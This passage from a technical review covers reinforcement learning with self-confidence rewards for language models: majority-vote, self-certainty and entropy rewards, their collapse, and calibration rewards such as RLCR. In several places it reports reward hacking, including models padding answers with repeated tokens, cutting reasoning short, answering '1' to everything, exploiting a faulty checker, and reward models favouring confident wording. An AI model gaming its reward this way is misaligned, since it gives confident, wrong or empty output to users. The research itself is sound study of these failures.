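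These probes mostly imitate an outside fact-checker at a much lower cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, against an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. The probes also used information that Gemma's written judgements missed. When Prasad and colleagues selected the best of 256 attempts per flagged claim, using the probes gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than using Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10.

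### Confidence rewards for reasoning

Most work on pure confidence rewards concerns mathematics. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) have the model generate ten answers to a question, each starting with a different one of its ten most likely first tokens. They measure confidence as the average gap between the two highest token probabilities, counting only the tokens of the final answer. They train a reward model to reproduce the ranking of answers by confidence, then use it to train the language model with PPO. A second version uses DPO, without a reward model.

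Training with PPO raised a Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 53.7% to 58.6%. Before this training, the model reached 58.5% when it returned the most confident of ten attempts. Training hardly improved on that selection, but it saves a lot of computation by making the ten attempts unnecessary. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, training raised the accuracy of Microsoft's small Phi-2 model from 54.5% to 61.1%, while selection reached 58.9%. Van Niekerk and colleagues recommend the method for refining reasoning, not for acquiring knowledge, since it may reinforce confident factual errors.

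Three other methods from 2025 use GRPO, so they score new answers throughout training. *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on the questions it will be tested on, without their answers. It samples 64 solutions to each problem, treats the most common final answer as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to the solutions that match it and 0 to the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a hard competition for school students, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a sample of the MATH problems.

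The AIME result is surprising because at the start of training the most common answer was right for only 37% of the problems. Zuo and colleagues explain it by "lucky hits". The model's wrong answers were so scattered that, even when the most common answer was wrong, most of the others differed from it and correctly got a reward of 0. By this count, 92% of the rewards were right, but that figure overstates how well the rewards guide training. If ten answers are all wrong and only two of them agree, eight of the ten rewards are correct, but training reinforces only the wrong answer that appeared twice. Critics of *TTRL* describe the same problem. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how a popular wrong answer can gain votes from round to round, and *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the majority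 may reflect a systematic bias.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward self-certainty, in a method called Intuitor. For each token, self-certainty measures how far the model's probabilities are from being spread evenly over its vocabulary V:

self-certainty = −(1/|V|) Σ ln(|V| × p(v))

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary, and the reward is its average over the response. The sum is 0 if every token is equally likely and grows as the probabilities become more uneven. After training on 7,500 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 61.2% on MATH-500, compared with 54.4% before training and 63.6% after training on correct answers. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, its score rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the model trained on correct maths answers scored 8.5%.

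*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents RENT, which rewards low token entropy, averaged over the response. It too trains and tests on the same questions, except for GSM8K, which has a separate training set. The study is useful mainly for its controls. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 50.2% over five benchmarks before training, 57.7% after training with RENT, 55.9% with TTRL and 55.5% with Intuitor. Rewarding only the correct answer format gave 52.8%, as did random rewards, so a reward with no information about the answers achieved about a third of RENT's gain.

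The seven methods differ in what they measure, how they train and what they were tested on.

| Work | Reward | Training | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Agreement on the subject of each claim | DPO | Biographies, medical answers |
| Zhang and colleagues | P(True) for each claim | DPO | Biographies, TruthfulQA |
| Prasad and colleagues | Probe trained on fact-checks | Reinforcement learning | Long factual answers |
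| van Niekerk and colleagues | Gap between the top two token probabilities | PPO or DPO | Arithmetic, everyday knowledge, elementary science |
| Zuo and colleagues | Match with the majority answer | GRPO | Maths, graduate science |
| Zhao and colleagues | Self-certainty | GRPO | Maths, code, following instructions, academic knowledge |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | Low token entropy | GRPO | Maths, graduate science |

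None of the three GRPO methods was tested on plain factual recall. The closest tests are GPQA, on graduate-level science, and MMLU-Pro, on many academic subjects, which are both multiple-choice and mix knowledge with reasoning. The gains on them are mostly small. Across six models, TTRL changed GPQA scores by between −1.4 and +4.9 points, while it raised MATH-500 scores by 7 to 40 points. Training Qwen2.5-3B with Intuitor, on maths only, raised its MMLU-Pro score from 37.7% to 37.9%.

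RENT raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on GPQA from 22.5% to 40.0%, but most of that gain probably came from the model giving answers in a format the grader could parse. The starting score was below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, and rewarding the answer format alone raised it to 34.0%.

### New accuracy or concentration on favoured answers

A model can become more accurate under these rewards without learning anything new. Suppose it faces ten questions. On seven, it gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other three, it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 20% of the time. Its average accuracy on a single attempt is 48%. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 70%, which a majority vote over many attempts would have scored before training. On the other three questions, its chance of being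 right falls from 20% to zero.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all rewards drawn from a model's own confidence work this way. They call it sharpening: training amplifies the preferences a model already has. A simplified case shows why. Training usually maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of the distance from the starting model. For a single question, with a reward of 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the rest, the best policy under this objective has

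new odds of the majority answer = old odds × e^(1/β)

"Canberra" starts at 60%, or odds of 1.5. With β = 0.5, the odds rise to about 11, a probability of 92%. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so "Sydney" would also have risen to 92% if it had started at 60%. Whether accuracy improves therefore depends on how often the model's most probable answers were right before training. He and colleagues find that performance eventually collapses with longer training.

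The GSM8K result from van Niekerk and colleagues, where training and selection gave almost the same accuracy, fits this account well, but TTRL's results fit it less well. If training only concentrated probability question by question, accuracy could not exceed the starting model's majority-vote score. After TTRL on a set of competition problems, however, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average single-attempt accuracy was more than 20 points above that score. The two accounts do not come from opposing groups, since Zuo is the first author of the TTRL paper and the project lead of the sharpening paper.

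Part of the excess probably comes from better-formed answers. Before training, the same model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% of the hardest. If mathematical ability had been the main limit, it would have done far better on the easy ones. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens against a limit of 3,072, so many may have been cut off before they were finished. After TTRL they averaged 624 tokens, and 71.2% were right. Unfinished answers can't add correct votes, so the majority vote before training was an artificially low ceiling.

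Formatting is a less likely explanation for DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already been trained extensively in reasoning and still improved from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME. Training on one maths benchmark also raised scores on others, because maths problems share methods. Reinforcing a method that tends to produce consistent answers on one problem can help with another, and the better model then produces better majority answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is still no general theory of when those majority answers are reliable enough to train on.

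Isolated facts offer much less room for this kind of improvement, because a model can't work out a person's birthday from other people's birthdays. The FactTune results are consistent with that. Confidence training made biographies more accurate without increasing the number of correct claims, except when Tian and colleagues started from Llama-2's chat version, where correct claims rose from 19.0 to 20.9 per biography. A model can choose which facts to mention in a biography, but not when it answers a direct question. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, and a reward for agreement would only teach it to give one of them consistently.

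## What goes wrong when confidence itself is maximised

A confidence reward does not depend on the correct answer, so a model can increase its reward by becoming more confident in the answers it already gives.

### How a wrong majority takes over

Suppose 60% of a model's sampled answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" are "Sydney", 30% are "Canberra" and 10% are "Melbourne". A majority reward reinforces "Sydney" and discourages "Canberra" as strongly as "Melbourne".

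After the update, the program samples the model again and takes a new vote, and "Sydney" wins by a larger margin. If every round reached the optimum given by the odds formula above, with β = 1, the odds of "Sydney" would grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, each round.

| Round | "Sydney" (average reward) | "Canberra" (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% |
| 1 | 80% | 15% |
| 2 | 92% | 6% |
| 3 | 97% | 2% |
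| 5 | 99.6% | 0.3% |

Real updates move only part of that distance, but in the same direction. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which keeps the push toward the majority answer strong as disagreement disappears. If nine samples say "Sydney" and one says "Canberra", the correct answer gets an advantage of −3. Once all samples say "Sydney", every advantage is zero, and training leaves the model fully confident and always wrong.

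He and colleagues prove that the leading answer's share converges to 100% as long as the same answer keeps winning the vote and each update raises its share. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof. To check the result, He and colleagues trained a model on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per step. The leading answers began with only 7% to 15% of the samples, more than any other answer but far from a majority, and had over 98% after 50 steps.

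They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on each of 25 problems separately, this time rewarding responses whose tokens had a high average log-probability. When the model always picked the most probable token, its answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already had.

### Five rewards on the same model

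He et al. then compared five confidence rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, tuning the settings for each. They trained on DAPO, about 17,000 competition maths problems, and tested on three school competitions. The five rewards failed in different ways. Early in training, majority voting did at least as well as training on correct answers, but its reward then kept rising while test accuracy fell.

| Reward | What raises it | How the model failed |
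|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Matching the most common final answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Token probabilities far from an even spread | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high product of token probabilities | Answers shrank |
| Average log-probability | A high average over the tokens written | Repetitive padding |
| Token entropy | Low average entropy | Repetitive padding |

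The probability reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, so the model can get a higher reward by cutting its reasoning short. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response scores 0.35 and a 100-token response scores 0.00003. He et al. suggest that averaging over length would probably reduce this bias, but two of the other rewards already do so, and they encourage padding. Suppose a response has 100 tokens of reasoning with a probability of 0.8 each. If the model adds 900 repeated tokens with a probability of 0.99 each, the geometric mean of the token probabilities rises from 0.80 to 0.97, though the reasoning is no better.

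Majority voting is immune to both tricks because it depends only on the final answer. He et al. attribute the slow decline under self-certainty to the way it compares the model's probabilities with an even spread, which pushes less hard than maximising probability directly. That advantage may not hold for other models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested majority voting and self-certainty on several models. Majority voting stayed stable only on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and self-certainty collapsed even on that model, after about 200 steps.

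Majority voting and confidence rewards also differ in how they damage other abilities. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that a model that collapses under majority voting still reasons in a mostly orderly way but ends with a consistent, wrong answer, and its scores on programming and general knowledge hold up. Self-certainty and entropy rewards concentrate the model's probability on a small set of tokens, which can affect anything it writes.

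### What decides when collapse comes

He et al. conclude that when a model collapses depends on its prior, meaning how well its confidence matched correctness before training, and not on engineering choices. They count a model as collapsed when fewer than 1% of its rewards agree with those an answer key would give. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, and the rewards for Qwen2.5-1.5B were almost all wrong by step 200. For a Qwen model of the same size that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, over 80% of the rewards stayed right throughout. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers.

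Their own tuning experiments, however, show that engineering choices strongly affect how soon models collapse. With a batch size of 1 instead of 64, training collapsed within 20 steps. With 32 samples per question, it collapsed within 180 steps, while runs with 8 samples lasted a full pass through the data. More votes make the result more reliable but also speed up the concentration. The most stable combination of settings lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes. The settings had much less effect on the order in which the models collapsed.

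A bigger model isn't necessarily safer, since Qwen3-1.7B lasted longer than Qwen3-4B. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) still describes the question of when label-free training works as unsettled.

### The same rise and fall in earlier studies

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority reward. On DAPO, test accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about twice its starting level and 75% of what training on correct answers eventually reached. Accuracy then collapsed, and by step 1,200 the model answered every problem with "1", surrounded by incoherent text.

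This is worse than the "Sydney" example, where each question keeps its own leading answer. Because a model uses the same weights for all questions, it can learn to win every vote by giving the same answer to everything, whether that answer is "1" or "I don't know".

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several models on 7,500 MATH problems with self-certainty, average log-probability or token entropy as the reward. The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved in four of their runs.

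| Model and reward | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, self-certainty | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, self-certainty | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, token entropy | 59.1 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, self-certainty | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |

The Instruct model, already trained to follow instructions, got worse from the start. Qwen3-4B kept most of its gain on MATH-500, but its score on AIME 2025, a harder and much smaller test, fell from 50.0% to 30.8% over the same 80 steps. The run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B may have been too short to show a collapse, since *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports that this model collapsed after about 200 steps.

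Much of the early gain was a matter of form. Qwen2.5-3B put 67 of its roughly 500 answers in the wrong format before training and only 3 at step 20. Counting correct answers in any format, it had 291 at the start, 289 at step 20 and 261 at step 40. (The paper's text gives 235 for step 40, but its own breakdown adds up to 261.)

Zhang et al. attribute the later decline to the loss of words such as "but", "wait" and "check", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning. The model's probabilities tend to be spread out (high entropy) at such points, so a confidence reward discourages these words. Their frequency in Qwen3-1.7B's responses fell by more than a third over 80 steps. He et al. doubt that entropy explains the timing of collapse, because the base models they tested started with higher entropy than their fine-tuned counterparts but collapsed sooner.

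### Reward models that prefer confident wording

Developers can also reward confidence unintentionally, by training on a reward model that imitates human ratings. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether such models score confident answers higher regardless of quality. They added a line stating a random confidence score out of 10, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to responses from RewardBench, a test set that pairs a better response with a worse one. When two copies of a response differed only in this line, the reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even for the worse responses. They also picked the worse response over the better one much more often when the worse one had the high confidence score and the better one had the low score.

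Leng and colleagues then trained Llama3-8B with PPO, using some prompts that asked the model to state its confidence. They compared this with ordinary PPO and with two fixes. These are the results on CommonsenseQA.

| Llama3-8B | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.208 | 0.589 | 71.8% |
| PPO without confidence requests | 0.173 | 0.582 | 76.4% |
| PPO with confidence requests | 0.222 | 0.511 | 77.5% |
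| Same, with a retrained reward model | 0.121 | 0.557 | 77.1% |
| Same, with an adjusted reward | 0.046 | 0.584 | 77.0% |

Asking the model for its confidence during training did the most harm. Its accuracy and calibration error then added up to almost 1, as they would if it stated full confidence in nearly every answer, and its AUROC was close to chance. The evidence is weaker for Leng and colleagues' claim that ordinary PPO worsens calibration. Llama's calibration error fell in nine of their twelve comparisons, probably partly because accuracy rose.

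One repair, PPO-M, trains the reward model further on copies of each response with high and low confidence attached. It minimises

loss = −log σ( R(better, high) − R(better, low) ) − log σ( R(worse, low) − R(worse, high) )

where R is the reward model's score. The loss falls as the reward model comes to prefer high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones.

The other repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence s (from 0 to 1) from the response, gets a score r for the rest, and computes

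adjusted reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

where r̄ is a running average of past scores. If r̄ is 1, a response that scores 1.5 earns 1.9 at 90% confidence and 1.1 at 10%. A response that scores 0.5 earns 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.9 at 10%.

Both repairs cut the calibration error on CommonsenseQA, but neither raised AUROC above its level before PPO, so the model's confidence was no more useful for deciding when to refuse. But a version for DPO raised Mistral-7B's AUROC on school maths problems from 0.525 to 0.718 when the model reasoned step by step.

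The adjusted reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so a model that expects to score even slightly above average earns the most reward by stating 100%, whatever its true chance of being right. And because r measures what raters like, a persuasive falsehood still earns a bonus for high confidence.

### Testing the safeguards

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model does little to prevent collapse, delaying it by only about 40 steps in the majority-voting runs by He and colleagues.

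Stopping early works better, if the developer has some correct answers. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 labelled problems, to find the best stopping point. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step as on the held-out problems, so stopping there kept almost all of the model's gain. But training may already have strengthened wrong answers to some questions by then, even if average accuracy is at its peak. Early stopping also yields no gain for a model that declines from the first step, like Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

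Shafayat and colleagues also tried taking majority answers from the starting model once and using them as fixed labels. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was similar to the best achieved when the votes were updated during training. Fixed labels remove the incentive to answer "1" to everything, because most problems have a different label. They don't help with a consistent mistake, since "Sydney" would become the fixed label.

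Training on frozen labels can also fail outright. He and colleagues took one vote among eight samples on each of 1,024 problems, then made 1,024 updates with the results. The reward reached its maximum while accuracy on all three competitions fell to zero. However, this run is weak evidence against frozen labels in normal training, because it reused old samples as well as old votes and had a batch size of 1, which led to quick collapse in their other runs too.

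Small datasets prevent general collapse, at least in short runs. When He and colleagues made 600 updates on datasets of different sizes, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but not with 512 or more. They suspect that with so few problems the model memorises answers instead of changing its general behaviour. When they trained it on 32 problems for which nearly all the leading answers were wrong, it ended up consistently wrong on those problems but still improved on the competition tests. A small dataset therefore protects performance only on questions outside it. This makes it a poor fit for isolated facts, since learning one doesn't help with another.

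Choosing easy questions has a similar drawback. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the third of DAPO questions that the starting model answered most consistently, and saw no collapse in three passes through the data. This selection needs no labels, but it leaves out most of the questions the model is unsure of and keeps those it consistently gets wrong.

Mixing verified answers into training has the least evidence. Shafayat and colleagues only propose it for future work. The closest test is an experiment by He and colleagues on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model checked its own solutions against the rules, and this check replaced confidence as the reward. Around step 200, the model began to exploit errors in the checking and the rewards became less accurate, but their accuracy then recovered. Final accuracy on new puzzles was well above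 the level reached with average log-probability as the reward.

However, checking a sum is much easier than working it out. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday can't check a proposed date either, so verified answers to questions like that have to come from outside the model.

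## Rewarding confidence reports that match correctness

An answer key can supply the outside check that rewards based only on confidence lack. If the reward compares the model's stated confidence with whether its answer is correct, high confidence increases the reward only when the answer is right. The exact formula determines whether the model learns to state its true chance of being right.

### Proper scoring rules

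A proper scoring rule gives the best average score for stating the true probability, and it is strictly proper if every other statement does worse. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts in 1950, is strictly proper. Let p be the chance that an answer is right and q the confidence the model states. The penalty is (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one, so on average it is

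p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

As in the formula for the value network, this is smallest at q = p and nowhere else.

Absolute error, the distance between confidence and outcome, looks similar but is not proper. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports confidence q, the average error is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p), which is linear in q. The report that minimizes it is therefore 0% when p is below one half and 100% when p is above.

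### Correctness minus squared error

In a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier penalty from the usual correctness reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows what a model with a 30% chance of being right earns for two confidence reports.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
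|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.3 × 0.99 − 0.7 × 0.81 = −0.27 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.3 × 0.51 − 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.09 |

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². An accurate report earns p², which grows with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its actual probability. Damani and colleagues prove this, and show that other proper scoring rules also work if they are bounded and the correctness term has enough weight. Without those conditions, the model can earn a higher reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer.

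Unlike a correctness reward, the reward also lets GRPO learn from a group of answers that are all wrong. Under RLCR, a wrong answer receives −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.04 at 20%, so training favours lower confidence on wrong answers.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs of text. A third of the questions included both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third included one, and a third included neither. The remaining paragraphs were irrelevant. A second set of runs used 15,000 maths problems. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward for correctness alone, then measured its confidence in several ways, including with a separate classifier of the same size.

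| Training and confidence signal | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: correctness, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA: correctness, token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA: correctness, classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Maths: correctness, stated confidence | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
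| Maths: correctness, classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Maths: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Maths: RLCR after a warm-up | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.78 |

RLCR cut the calibration error of stated confidence from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA and from 0.26 to 0.10 on maths, with almost no loss of accuracy. The HotpotQA figures for the model trained on correctness match what it would get by stating 100% confidence in every answer.

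Much of the gain, however, comes from learning the model's average accuracy. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.235, not far from RLCR's 0.21. RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 is better evidence that the model learned to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but the token probabilities of the correctness-trained model had a slightly higher AUROC, despite being very poorly calibrated.

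The warm-up on maths used 500 uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. This warm-up raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78, matching the classifier.

RLCR differs from ordinary training in both its reward and its prompt, which asks the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a confidence score. Damani and colleagues separated the effects of the prompt and the reward on HotpotQA.

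| Training reward | Written analysis in the test | Calibration error | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Yes | 0.03 | 62.1% | 249 |
| RLCR | No | 0.09 | 61.7% | 113 |
| Correctness | Yes | 0.34 | 62.3% | 224 |
| Correctness | No | 0.37 | 63.0% | 92 |

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Asking the correctness-trained model for an analysis barely improved its calibration, while the RLCR model stayed fairly well calibrated without one and wrote less than half as much. But the RLCR model had written analyses throughout training, so the test doesn't show that training without them would have worked as well.

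Damani and colleagues also checked whether the confidence reports were consistent with one another. If a model gives different answers to a question with one right answer, its confidence in them should add up to no more than 100%. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals clustered closely around 100%.

### Earlier rewards and the logarithmic rule

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SaySelf*, had already used squared error as a reward, after imitation training. For the imitation stage, they sampled 100 answers to each of 90,000 HotpotQA questions and grouped similar answers. GPT-4 compared the groups and wrote a first-person account of what the model was unsure about. The model then learned to reproduce a right answer, this account and a confidence score from 1 to 10, based on the share of samples in the right answer's group. This stage excluded questions that the model got wrong in every sample.

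The second stage used PPO with the reward 1 − 2(c − q)². Unlike RLCR, it gives the same reward to a wrong answer at zero confidence as to a right answer at full confidence. Xu and colleagues report lower calibration error with accuracy maintained. However, they measure calibration error by averaging the absolute gap between confidence and correctness on each answer, so a perfectly calibrated model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence would score a poor 0.48.

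In the same year, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, in *LACIE*, trained models on how confident an answer sounds, which depends on tone and detail as well as on any stated number. A speaker model answers a trivia question several times. A listener model reads each response with the answer itself blanked out, so that it has to judge by the wording, and accepts or rejects it. The method ranks the responses as follows:

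1. right and accepted, or wrong and rejected
2. right but rejected
3. wrong but accepted

DPO then trains the speaker on about 14,000 pairs of better and worse responses. AUROC, measured by the listener's acceptance, rose by an average of 20.7 points across three models. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tested the method on people, who accepted 47% fewer wrong answers once the speaker was trained, without rejecting significantly more right ones. The trained models also began to refuse some questions without being told to. The ranking probably explains this, because it puts responses that are not right and that the listener rejects in the top group, and "I don't know" is such a response. The refusals raised the share of accepted answers that were right, but some right answers were lost.

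Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, returned to stated numbers and used the logarithmic scoring rule. The reward is ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so its average is

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this average is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. The curve bends downward everywhere, so the average is highest at q = p and the rule is strictly proper.

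The logarithmic rule penalizes nearly certain wrong answers much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong answer at 100% confidence would receive a reward of minus infinity, which no training algorithm can use. Bani-Harouni and colleagues therefore clip confidence to between 0.001 and 0.999, which limits the loss to ln 0.001 ≈ −6.9 before they rescale the rewards. For a model with a 30% chance of being right, moving from 90% to 100% stated confidence raises the average Brier penalty from 0.57 to 0.70, while the clipped logarithmic penalty nearly triples, from 1.64 to 4.84. The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and under this reward, stating 10 earns more on average than stating 9 only when the chance of being right is above about 98%.

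During training, the model writes an answer, which stays fixed while PPO adjusts only how the model reports its confidence. The model therefore can't increase its reward by choosing answers that are easy to score. On TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B's confidence reports improved greatly, while its accuracy stayed at 63.1%.

| Confidence signal for Llama-3-8B | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 0.346 | 0.586 |
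| Agreement among ten samples | 0.113 | 0.821 |
| Trained probe | 0.019 | 0.817 |
| Stated, after Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 |

Bani-Harouni and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The probe had the lower calibration error on all four, but Rewarding Doubt had the higher AUROC on three. AUROC matters more for refusal, since calibration can be corrected afterwards by relabelling the confidence scores. Training with Rewarding Doubt also cut the calibration error from 0.532 to 0.082 on QAMPARI, where each question has several right answers and the model gives a separate confidence for each answer.

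### Averaging over every penalty for errors

Wu and colleagues motivate the choice of squared error among proper rules by deriving it from the decision to answer or refuse. Suppose a user wants an answer only if its chance of being right is at least t. A scoring scheme that matches this preference gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Multiplying these rewards by 2(1 − t) and adding 2t − 1 gives 1, 2t − 1 and −1. For any given t, the better choice stays the same, but the reward for a wrong answer no longer goes to minus infinity as t approaches 1.

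Now let the model state a confidence q, and let a program show the answer if q is at least t and refuse otherwise. If t is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the program answers for every t up to q and refuses for the rest. The refusals contribute

∫ from q to 1 of (2t − 1) dt = q − q²

A right answer adds 1 × q to this and a wrong one adds −1 × q. The average reward is therefore

- right: q + q − q² = 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)²
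- wrong: −q + q − q² = −q²

This is the RLCR reward. Training on it prepares a model for a user whose tolerance for errors is unknown. If very lenient and very strict users are more common than moderate ones, the same averaging can produce a clipped logarithmic rule with a bonus for correctness.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on competition maths. They tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems.

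| Model and confidence signal | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before this training, stated | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.599 | 0.715 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.518 | 0.786 |
| Brier reward, stated | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.161 | 0.902 |
| Logarithmic reward, stated | 36.4% | 0.174 | 0.179 | 0.854 |
| Correctness reward, value network | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.141 | 0.881 |
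| GPT-5, stated | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.208 | 0.706 |

After training with the Brier reward, a 4-billion-parameter model's confidence separated correct from incorrect answers much better than that of GPT-5, which Wu and colleagues only prompted for its confidence. The small model had been trained on similar problems, so the comparison shows what the training can achieve but doesn't show that the small model is better at judging its own answers in general.

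PPO's value network, which also learns by minimising squared error, is a strong alternative to the Brier reward. It had the best calibration error and Brier score in the table. Wu and colleagues also use their own measure of hallucination reduction, which is the improvement in the ratio of right to wrong answers over all thresholds, on a logarithmic scale. The value network scored 1.20, the Brier reward 0.80 and GPT-5 0.21. On the easier AIME 2024, the Brier reward scored higher than the value network, at 1.15 against 1.05. A developer who already uses PPO and can keep the value network alongside the model may gain little from a special reward.

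The value network failed to judge single steps of a solution correctly. Its score fell when the model noticed a contradiction, not at the earlier step that caused it. Stated confidence worked better. In this version, the model writes its solution as a series of claims, each with a confidence value and a short reason for that value. The answer key covers only the final answer, so a program must combine the claims' confidence values into one before computing the Brier reward.

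Multiplying the confidences of individual claims can hide overconfidence in each one. If a wrong solution has ten claims at 80% each, the product is a reasonable 11%, even though every claim's confidence is too high. With the minimum, the solution's confidence is 11% only if the weakest claim's is, which gives the model an incentive to identify that claim. With GPT-5 judging the claims, AUROC for single claims rose from 0.617 before training to 0.741 with the product and 0.788 with the minimum. For whole solutions, the product was slightly better, at 0.883 against 0.863. Because the steps of a solution depend on each other, Wu and colleagues propose highlighting doubtful claims instead of deleting them.

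### What calibration costs in accuracy

In theory, the calibration term in RLCR does not reduce accuracy, since the best policy still gives the answer most likely to be right. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that accuracy and calibration nevertheless conflict during training. Their proof assumes that the model's average confidence exceeds its accuracy and that its correct responses tend to be more confident than its incorrect ones. Training for accuracy makes the correct responses more probable, which raises average confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. The gradients for the two goals therefore push the model in opposing directions.

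This proof is weaker because it treats accuracy as fixed when it computes the calibration gradient. Moving one percentage point of probability from wrong responses to right ones raises accuracy by one point and average confidence by at most one point, so the gap between confidence and accuracy can't widen.

A more likely source of trouble is the use of one reward for the whole response. At 10% confidence, a right answer earns 0.19 and a wrong one earns −0.01. A wrong answer at 60% earns −0.36. The two wrong answers differ by 0.35, while the right and wrong answers at 10% differ by only 0.20, so the reasoning in the 60% answer is penalized heavily for a badly chosen confidence level. This would matter most on hard problems, where an honest model often states low confidence.

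Ma and colleagues' experiments fit that explanation. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems and asked the trained models for their confidence. On AIME 2024, accuracy was 40.0% after training on correctness and 32.8% after RLCR, a gap of about two problems on a 30-problem test. RLCR also did worse on AIME 2025 but better on the three easier tests. Average accuracy over all five tests was close, at 57.4% for correctness and 56.5% for RLCR.

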